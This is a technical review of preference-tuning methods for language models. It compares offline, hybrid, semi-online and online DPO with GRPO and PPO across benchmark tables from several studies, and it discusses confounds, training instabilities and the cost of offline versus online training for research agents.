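That reasoning suggests combining the sources within a pair. Zhou and colleagues did this in their "hybrid" setting. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they took five samples from the starting model and one response from GPT-4 Turbo, and had GPT-4 Turbo score all six. The chosen response had one of the top two scores, and the rejected response was a random one that scored at least a point lower. Either response could come from either source. The table gives length-controlled win rates, with standard deviations in parentheses.

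| Training data | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, WPO | Llama-3, DPO | Llama-3, WPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 20.6% (0.7) | 24.4% (1.4) | 28.2% (0.5) | 33.8% (1.3) |
| Hybrid | 37.9% (1.2) | 42.0% (1.7) | 44.2% (1.2) | 45.8% (1.3) |

With WPO, the hybrid data also beat purely on-policy pairs for both models. When trained on only one kind of pair, Mistral did slightly better with off-policy pairs and Llama-3 with on-policy ones. Sun and colleagues found the same split.

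The size of the hybrid gain is hard to interpret because GPT-4 Turbo wrote some of the training responses, labelled all of them, supplied AlpacaEval's baseline answers and judged the trained model's answers. Other tests did not show the same improvement. Llama-3 averaged 71.6 on six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks after DPO on UltraFeedback and 70.4 after DPO on the hybrid data. Hybrid training with WPO cut Llama-3's GSM8K accuracy from 75.8% to 66.7%.

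Pan and colleagues tried smaller shares of the model's own text. For 10% or 20% of the prompts, Tülu-3-8B-SFT wrote eight responses per prompt, and the best of them replaced one response in the original pair. According to the paper's appendix, the model's response became the chosen one if it outscored the original chosen response. Otherwise, it became the rejected one. The main text, however, describes the model's responses only as rejected ones.

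| Average reward of chosen responses | Share of pairs with the model's own response | Length-controlled win rate | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.93 | 0% | 34.5% | 80.8 | 58.6 |
| −0.93 | 10% | 39.4% | 82.2 | 56.7 |
| −0.93 | 20% | 39.2% | 81.9 | 56.4 |
| −4.18 | 0% | 25.8% | 79.3 | 56.1 |
| −4.18 | 10% | 27.7% | 80.0 | 56.2 |
| −4.18 | 20% | 27.4% | 79.6 | 56.2 |

With good chosen responses, changing a tenth of the pairs raised the win rate by almost 5 points but lowered the TruthfulQA score by about 2. With poorer chosen responses, the win rate rose by at most 1.9 points, and probably less, because the fourth row is inconsistent. It gives the scores of the run with the second-worst chosen responses, but its reward of −4.18 belongs to the middle ones. The run with the middle ones reached 26.7%, which would make the gain 1.0 point. Pan and colleagues conclude that a model's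 own responses add to good offline data but cannot make up for bad data.

Pan and colleagues found no further gain from doubling the share of on-policy data from 10% to 20%, whereas SimpleMix worked best with an equal split. The results are compatible because SimpleMix's on-policy pairs contain two of the model's responses, while Pan and colleagues' pairs contain one. Pan and colleagues also did not test shares above 20%, citing other work that found training less stable with more on-policy data.

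They took their procedure from Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, whose recipe shows how a team building a complete model handled the choice. The developers compared datasets with the same prompts and found that including responses from the SFT model gave a better average on their benchmarks than using other models' responses alone. The final mixture for the 8-billion-parameter model had 271,409 pairs:

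| Prompts | Pairs |
|---|---|
| From the SFT data, with both responses from other models | 96,911 |
| From the SFT data, with one response from the SFT model | 19,444 |
| From the SFT data, with added instructions to follow | 65,530 |
| UltraFeedback, cleaned | 41,635 |
| Synthetic instruction-following prompts | 19,890 |
| WildChat, a collection of real user conversations | 17,207 |
| WildChat, with added instructions to follow | 10,792 |

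In the first two rows, one pair in six includes the SFT model's own response, a share within the range that Pan and colleagues tested. The mixture does not label the other subsets by source, so the overall share is unclear. *Tülu 3*'s developers also adjusted several things besides the source of the responses, including which prompts to use and which skills to cover. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compares the resulting dataset with four other open ones, but the datasets also differ in their prompts, writers and labels, so the comparison cannot isolate what the SFT model's own responses contribute.

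## How much of the gap with online reinforcement learning disappears

PPO and GRPO use a different loss from offline DPO, and they also score new responses throughout training. Lanchantin and colleagues tested how much of DPO's shortfall comes from its pairs by giving DPO new responses too and comparing it with GRPO. Every run started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and all the methods used the same labeller on a given task. The "offline" pairs came from the starting checkpoint, so the experiment measures the harm from stale samples, not from other models' responses.

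### Scores at each refresh interval

For mathematics, the researchers trained on NuminaMath, a collection of problems with known answers, and used a program to check each final answer. They removed proofs, multiple-choice questions and synthetic problems, which left 261,440 problems. The table gives accuracy in percent on three tests, averaged over 50 answers per problem, with the reported error in parentheses. The interval $s$ is the number of updates between refreshes of the sampling model.

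| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 (1.6) | 33.9 (0.6) | 23.7 (5.2) |
| Offline DPO ($s=\infty$) | 53.7 (1.6) | 36.4 (0.6) | 28.8 (7.0) |
| Semi-online DPO ($s=100$) | 58.9 (1.2) | 39.3 (0.4) | 35.1 (5.3) |
| Semi-online DPO ($s=10$) | 57.2 (1.1) | 39.4 (0.5) | 31.4 (4.3) |
| Online DPO ($s=1$) | 58.7 (1.2) | 39.6 (0.5) | 32.9 (5.2) |
| GRPO | 58.1 (1.3) | 38.8 (0.5) | 33.6 (5.1) |

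The open-ended chat experiments used 1,000 prompts from WildChat and scored the responses with Athene, an 8-billion-parameter reward model. DPO trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, while GRPO used the scores directly. Two versions of GPT-4 judged the results on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0 and on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts.

| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
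|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO ($s=\infty$) | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO ($s=10$) | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO ($s=5$) | 78.7 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO ($s=1$) | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

(The headings in the paper's own chat table appear to swap the two middle columns. The order here follows the format of the error ranges and a second table that repeats some of the scores. It puts offline DPO's AlpacaEval gain under GPT-4o at 7 points, where the printed headings would put it at 17.)

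The share of the gap that more frequent sampling closes is

$$\frac{\text{score at interval } s-\text{score of offline DPO}}{\text{score of GRPO}-\text{score of offline DPO}}.$$

On Math500, for example, online DPO gained 5.0 points over offline DPO and GRPO gained 4.4, so online DPO closed 114% of the gap between offline DPO and GRPO. A share above 100% means online DPO scored higher than GRPO.

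| Test | Gap in points | $s=100$ | $s=10$ | $s=5$ | $s=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math500 | 4.4 | 118% | 80% | – | 114% |
| NuminaMath | 2.4 | 121% | 125% | – | 133% |
| AMC23 | 4.8 | 131% | 54% | – | 85% |
| AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo | 22.0 | – | 129% | 116% | 136% |
| Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo | 16.7 | – | 126% | 134% | 131% |
| AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | 19.7 | – | 110% | 97% | 119% |
| Arena-Hard, GPT-4o | 16.1 | – | 30% | 72% | 76% |

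Online DPO closed the whole gap on five of the seven measures and at least three-quarters of it on the other two. If we add up the points within each task, it closed 106% of the gap in mathematics and 117% in chat. The individual percentages are less precise than they look, especially in mathematics, where the gaps are small. On AMC23, the gap is no larger than the reported error. The reported errors cover only variation from sampling answers or from judging, and the paper describes no repeated training runs.

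Online DPO and GRPO were within a point of each other on every math test. In chat, neither method was clearly better: online DPO led by 8 points on AlpacaEval with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, while GRPO led by 4 on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge. Both methods draw new samples during training, and this mattered much more than the choice between their losses.

Offline DPO used samples only from the starting checkpoint, but it still achieved between 50% and 59% of GRPO's improvement over that checkpoint on the math tests, and between 27% and 54% in chat.

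### What else changed along with the interval

In the mathematics experiments, the semi-online and online runs also updated the reference model, while offline DPO kept the starting checkpoint as its reference. Updating the reference lets the policy move further from the starting checkpoint for the same penalty, so it may account for some of the gain. The chat experiments avoid this confound because every DPO run kept the original reference and the same $\beta$ of 0.01, and refreshing the sampler still gave large gains.

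The chat runs have a different problem, which is repetition. With 32 prompts per update, 1,500 updates go through the 1,000 prompts 48 times. The online run wrote and labelled new responses on each pass, producing about 48,000 pairs. If the offline run reused a single set of pairs, as the paper's description suggests, it had only 1,000. The researchers picked the best checkpoint on held-out prompts, which would have limited the damage from overfitting but added no new pairs. Offline DPO on 48,000 pairs from the starting checkpoint would show how much of the chat gap comes from the age of the pairs and how much from their number. Lanchantin and colleagues do not report that run.

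### Instabilities during training

An interval of 100 updates worked as well as any other in mathematics but was too unstable in chat at the chosen settings. In chat, 100 updates cover the prompts about three times.

Online DPO in mathematics could collapse into very short answers, which lowered its validation reward. The collapse was more likely when the reference model stayed fixed or when training went faster. At the start of training, the model's short answers were correct more often than its long ones, so the chosen response in a pair tended to be the shorter one. In unstable runs, this shift towards short answers became extreme. When training stayed stable, answers gradually grew longer. In chat, responses drifted longer because Athene tends to give higher rewards to long responses, so the researchers divided the reward by length when they chose a checkpoint.

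Entropy, the model's average uncertainty about its next token, fell sharply in all the math runs except the offline one, under both DPO and GRPO. The exception may be an artefact, since the offline run's samples came from the starting checkpoint and so could not show a change in the trained model. Rewarding higher entropy did not reliably prevent the fall.

Some DPO runs diverged suddenly, which Lanchantin and colleagues attribute to the Adam optimiser. Adam divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size plus a small constant. When the gradient is close to zero and the constant is tiny, noise can produce a full-sized step. Raising the constant made divergence rarer, and the math runs used $10^{-4}$ while the chat runs used $10^{-8}$.

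Changes to the loss made almost no difference. The researchers tried adding an SFT term on the chosen response, averaging the DPO loss over every possible pair of correct and incorrect answers, and combining that average with the GRPO loss. None clearly improved on ordinary semi-online or online DPO, which is further evidence that the loss did not cause offline DPO's weaker performance.

Generating new samples during training did not preserve abilities that the preference labels did not measure. Online DPO on WildChat alone cut Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on WildChat and mathematics together gave 57.3% on Math500, close to the result for mathematics alone, and the AlpacaEval score, with GPT-4o as judge, rose slightly from 62.8% to 65.6%.

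### What earlier comparisons changed

Earlier comparisons that favoured online training varied more than the age of the samples. Guo and colleagues kept the DPO loss but changed both the responses and the labeller. Human raters preferred the online model in 64% of summarization comparisons and the offline model in 8%, with the rest tied. Offline DPO also overfitted, and its win rate against the SFT model fell sharply after about 3,500 updates, while the online model's kept rising.

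They then asked raters to choose the best of four summaries. Raters chose online DPO 58% of the time, offline DPO 7%, reinforcement learning with human feedback 6%, and reinforcement learning with AI feedback 3%. Both reinforcement learning methods also trained on samples from the current policy, yet raters picked their summaries no more often than offline DPO's. Sampling from the current policy therefore cannot be the whole reason for online DPO's lead. The labeller may also explain part of the lead, because online DPO got its judgments directly from a large language model, without a reward model in between. However, raters chose only the best summary, so these results are weak evidence of how the other three methods rank against each other.

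In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) compared offline DPO with PPO, which differ in both the algorithm and the source of the responses. They partly separated these two factors by also testing iterative DPO, which trains on new responses from the latest model, labeled by a reward model or program tests.

| Test | Offline DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO | Share of gap closed |
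|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dialogues, average reward | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 | 63% |
| SafeRLHF, safe responses | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 111% |
| SafeRLHF, helpfulness score | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 | None |
| CodeContests, problems solved | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% | 14% |

Iterative DPO matched PPO on safety and came closer to it in dialogue, but it failed on helpfulness and programming. The helpfulness result depends partly on which pairs the researchers kept. The offline run in the table left out pairs in which both responses were safe, which were the pairs labeled for helpfulness. With those pairs included, offline DPO scored +2.46 for helpfulness, above PPO, but only 80.8% of its responses were safe.

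The programming result is harder to reconcile with the later math result. Before preference training, the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model solved 15.2% of the CodeContests problems, so both versions of DPO made it much worse. On APPS, another set of programming problems, iterative DPO again failed to improve on SFT at any of three model sizes. When the model wrote no correct program for an APPS problem, Xu and colleagues used the dataset's solution as the chosen response and the model's failed program as the rejected one. Such mixed pairs also caused difficulties in the mathematics and safety experiments. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped problems for which the model produced no correct answer, and they updated the model that generated the responses far more often than iterative DPO does.

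Tuning may matter as much as any of this. The first PPO configuration that Xu and colleagues tried solved 18.0% of the easiest APPS problems, compared with 38.6% for SFT. Normalising PPO's estimates of how much better each outcome was than expected raised this to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and a slowly updated reference model raised it to 44.4%. Iterative DPO scored 34.2%, well above the untuned PPO. The paper reports no comparable tuning of DPO for programming.

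Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, also changed the algorithm and the source of the responses together, but they kept the preference data the same. They trained Tülu 2 13B with DPO on five datasets, and for PPO they trained a reward model on the same pairs and sampled responses to the same prompts. PPO's average over 11 benchmarks was 0.7 points higher than DPO's. PPO scored 2.9 points higher in coding, 2.3 higher in safety and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. The choice of dataset mattered far more, with DPO's average ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

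The table sets out what each comparison changed.

| Comparison | Algorithm | Responses | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, offline and online DPO | Same | Fixed dataset, then current policy | Human, then PaLM 2-L |
| Xu and colleagues, offline DPO and PPO | Changed | Fixed dataset, then current policy | Dataset, then reward model or tests |
| Ivison and colleagues, offline DPO and PPO | Changed | Fixed dataset, then current policy | Dataset, then reward model trained on it |
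| Swamy and colleagues, offline and "online" DPO | Same | Fixed dataset, then one set of samples from the policy | Dataset, then reward model trained on it |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, offline and online DPO | Same | Starting checkpoint, then current policy | Same labeller |

The last two rows show the effects of different steps. Swamy and colleagues replaced other models' responses with one set of the policy's own samples and gained 10 to 12 points in win rate. Lanchantin and colleagues started with one set of the policy's own samples and measured the gain from refreshing them. Both steps helped, but the models, tasks and measures differ, so we cannot add the gains to calculate DPO's total dependence on its data.

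### Why relabelled samples can help

The gain Swamy and colleagues found needs an explanation. Their reward model learned from the same pairs as offline DPO, so it could add no information about what people prefer. In principle, one could also compute the best policy for the reward model without drawing any samples.

One pass of offline DPO followed by a pass on new samples labelled by the reward model did better than two passes of offline DPO. Both versions took the same number of gradient steps, so extra training did not explain the gain. The version with new samples also did better on the training objective, which combines fit to the human labels with closeness to the reference model, so the gain was not an artifact of using GPT-4o as the judge.

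Their explanation starts from what each model has to learn. A reward model scores a finished response, whereas a policy has to choose every token before it knows how the response will end. If $s$ is the text so far and $a$ is a possible next token, then with $\beta=1$ and no reference model the best policy chooses $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, where

$$Q(s,a)=\log\sum_{y\text{ beginning with }s,a}e^{r(y)}.$$

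The sum runs over every response that could follow. Suppose a response can open with A or B, and each opening has three possible endings. The responses that open with A have rewards of 3, 0 and 0, and those that open with B each have a reward of 2. The sums are $e^3+1+1\approx 22.1$ and $3e^2\approx 22.2$, so the best policy opens with each about half the time, even though the response with the highest reward opens with A. A reward model can learn these six rewards separately, but the policy has to combine all six before it writes its first token. A real summary has far more possible endings to combine.

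Swamy and colleagues make the same point in a footnote about mazes. A model can recognise a good route just by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall. To produce one, the model must take the right turn at every junction, and the preference data would have to cover all of those choices.

A DPO policy's implicit reward is a sum of such token-level terms, so DPO has to learn this harder function directly from the labels. A separate reward model of the same size can learn a simple rule instead. Training a policy on its scores limits the search to policies that are optimal for some simple rule, a much smaller set than all the policies that fit the labels. The researchers prove that offline training would reach the same policy if it were limited to that set, provided the policy can represent the optimum exactly. The only practical way they know to impose this limit is to train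 the reward model first.

Their evidence for the premise is that reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of many summaries nearly as well as models of the same size, and much larger ones did no better. Judging summaries evidently does not take a large model, but this may not hold for other tasks. When Ivison and colleagues enlarged their reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters on the same pairs, the improvement over SFT from selecting the best of several responses rose from 5.8 to 10.3 points on the benchmark average.

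The theory also predicts that offline DPO would match online reinforcement learning if it had unlimited preference data, but the gap did not narrow as the dataset grew. The researchers conclude that summarization would need far more data than they had, which is possible but leaves the prediction untested.

The argument can explain the benefit of refreshing in semi-online DPO only indirectly. Checking a math answer against a key is easier than solving the problem, but the same program labelled the offline pairs, so this difference was present in every run. Each refresh, however, uses the checker to label more pairs, and those pairs concern mistakes the model is making at that point.

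### Reward models, new labels and compute

A separate reward model is a plausible cause of the gap in comparisons where offline DPO didn't use one. It cannot explain the gap that Lanchantin and colleagues found, because offline and online training used the same labeller there. A better reward model also helped PPO less than one might expect. The 70-billion-parameter reward model raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 53.0% to 58.0%, but raised the average over all benchmarks only from 62.2 to 62.8.

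New information from the labeller is harder to rule out. Athene and the math checker did not derive their judgments from the policy's training pairs, so each verdict on a new response gave the policy information that earlier verdicts did not contain. The same is true of PaLM 2-L in the experiments by Guo and colleagues. When they instructed it to prefer short summaries, which no fixed set of human labels did, average length fell from about 120 tokens to 40, and the summaries were still better than the SFT model's.

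In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma et al. (2024) attribute virtually all of the improvement from reinforcement learning with AI feedback to the common practice of collecting SFT data from a weaker model (such as GPT-3.5) than the one that gives the feedback (such as GPT-4). Plain SFT on GPT-4's answers did better than the existing two-stage pipelines. When the labeller is much stronger than the source of the SFT data, an online method's gain may therefore come largely from access to the stronger model.

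In the DeepMind replay experiments, training on a shuffled archive with every label from an online run usually left most of the gap, so labels probably don't explain all of it. Those experiments used IPO and small models, though. The closest equivalent for a modern chat model would be the missing run with 48,000 pairs from the starting checkpoint.

Compute also differs, even at the same number of gradient steps, because online training has to generate and label responses at every step. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 H200 GPUs for training and 8 more to generate responses. A longer refresh interval reduces the time spent waiting for responses but not the number generated, and the paper gives no timings. DPO uses less memory than GRPO because a training step needs only two responses per prompt instead of the whole group. In mathematics, GRPO did better with groups of eight (58.1% on Math500)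 than four (55.7%), and groups of twelve brought no further gain.

Labelling can take more compute than generation when the labeller is a large model. Guo and colleagues queried PaLM 2-L with each pair in both orders, because language models may favour whichever response comes first. At 128 pairs per update, 12,000 updates would require about 3 million queries. People could not label at that rate, so online DPO depends on an automatic labeller and takes on its biases.

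### Research agents trained offline

Sampling costs far more when each response involves searching the web. Swamy and colleagues' account suggests that online training should have a larger advantage on such tasks, since a long chain of decisions is much harder to produce than to judge. But in *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that offline training is enough. Their 8-billion-parameter agent answers difficult questions through many rounds of searching and reading.

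OffSeeker started as Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on 33,000 successful trajectories (full records of an agent's reasoning, searches and results) written by stronger models. This fine-tuned model then wrote several trajectories for each new task, and a language model scored them. Pairing the two best with the two worst gave up to four pairs per task and about 21,000 in total. These pairs are on-policy in the loose sense, like the offline pairs in the math and chat experiments, so OffSeeker's results are not evidence for using other models' responses in DPO.

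The table compares OffSeeker with agents that other groups trained with online reinforcement learning. GAIA and the two BrowseComp tests require web research, and Humanity's Last Exam consists of hard academic questions.

| Agent | GAIA | BrowseComp, Chinese | BrowseComp, English | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker-8B, SFT | 47.6 | 24.2 | 10.6 | 11.7 |
| OffSeeker-8B, SFT and offline DPO | 51.5 | 26.6 | 12.8 | 13.8 |
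| WebExplorer-8B, online | 47.6 | 31.8 | 14.6 | 12.4 |
| WebSailor-v2-30B, SFT | 66.0 | 28.3 | 24.4 | 23.9 |
| WebSailor-v2-30B, online | 74.1 | 44.1 | 35.3 | 30.6 |

OffSeeker and WebExplorer are the same size, and each led on two of these four tests and on one of the two others that Zhou and colleagues used. OffSeeker also scored slightly higher than the older WebSailor-32B on the Chinese test, by 26.6 to 25.5. But most of OffSeeker's performance came from SFT. Offline DPO added between 1.0 and 3.9 points on the six tests, whereas online training added between 6.7 and 15.8 points to WebSailor-v2 on the four in the table. For DeepDive-9B, however, online training raised the English score by only 0.7 points and lowered the Chinese one by 0.6. These agents differ in size, SFT data and tools, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of online training.

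Zhou and colleagues ran GRPO on an 8-billion-parameter model after SFT, but mainly to measure how much money and compute it needed, and they tracked its score only on a sample of the Chinese test. Fifty steps cost about $350 in search fees. Each step took 20 to 30 minutes on 64 GPUs, so the run needed between 1,100 and 1,600 GPU-hours. Large bursts of searches also risked hitting the search provider's rate limits.

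The reported search cost of zero for offline training excludes the searches needed to generate the trajectories. Four trajectories for each of about 5,000 tasks, at 11 searches per trajectory, would cost around $230 at the same prices, not counting the trajectories used for SFT. Offline training still has a practical advantage because a team can reuse the stored trajectories to try different settings, while each online run requires paying for new searches.
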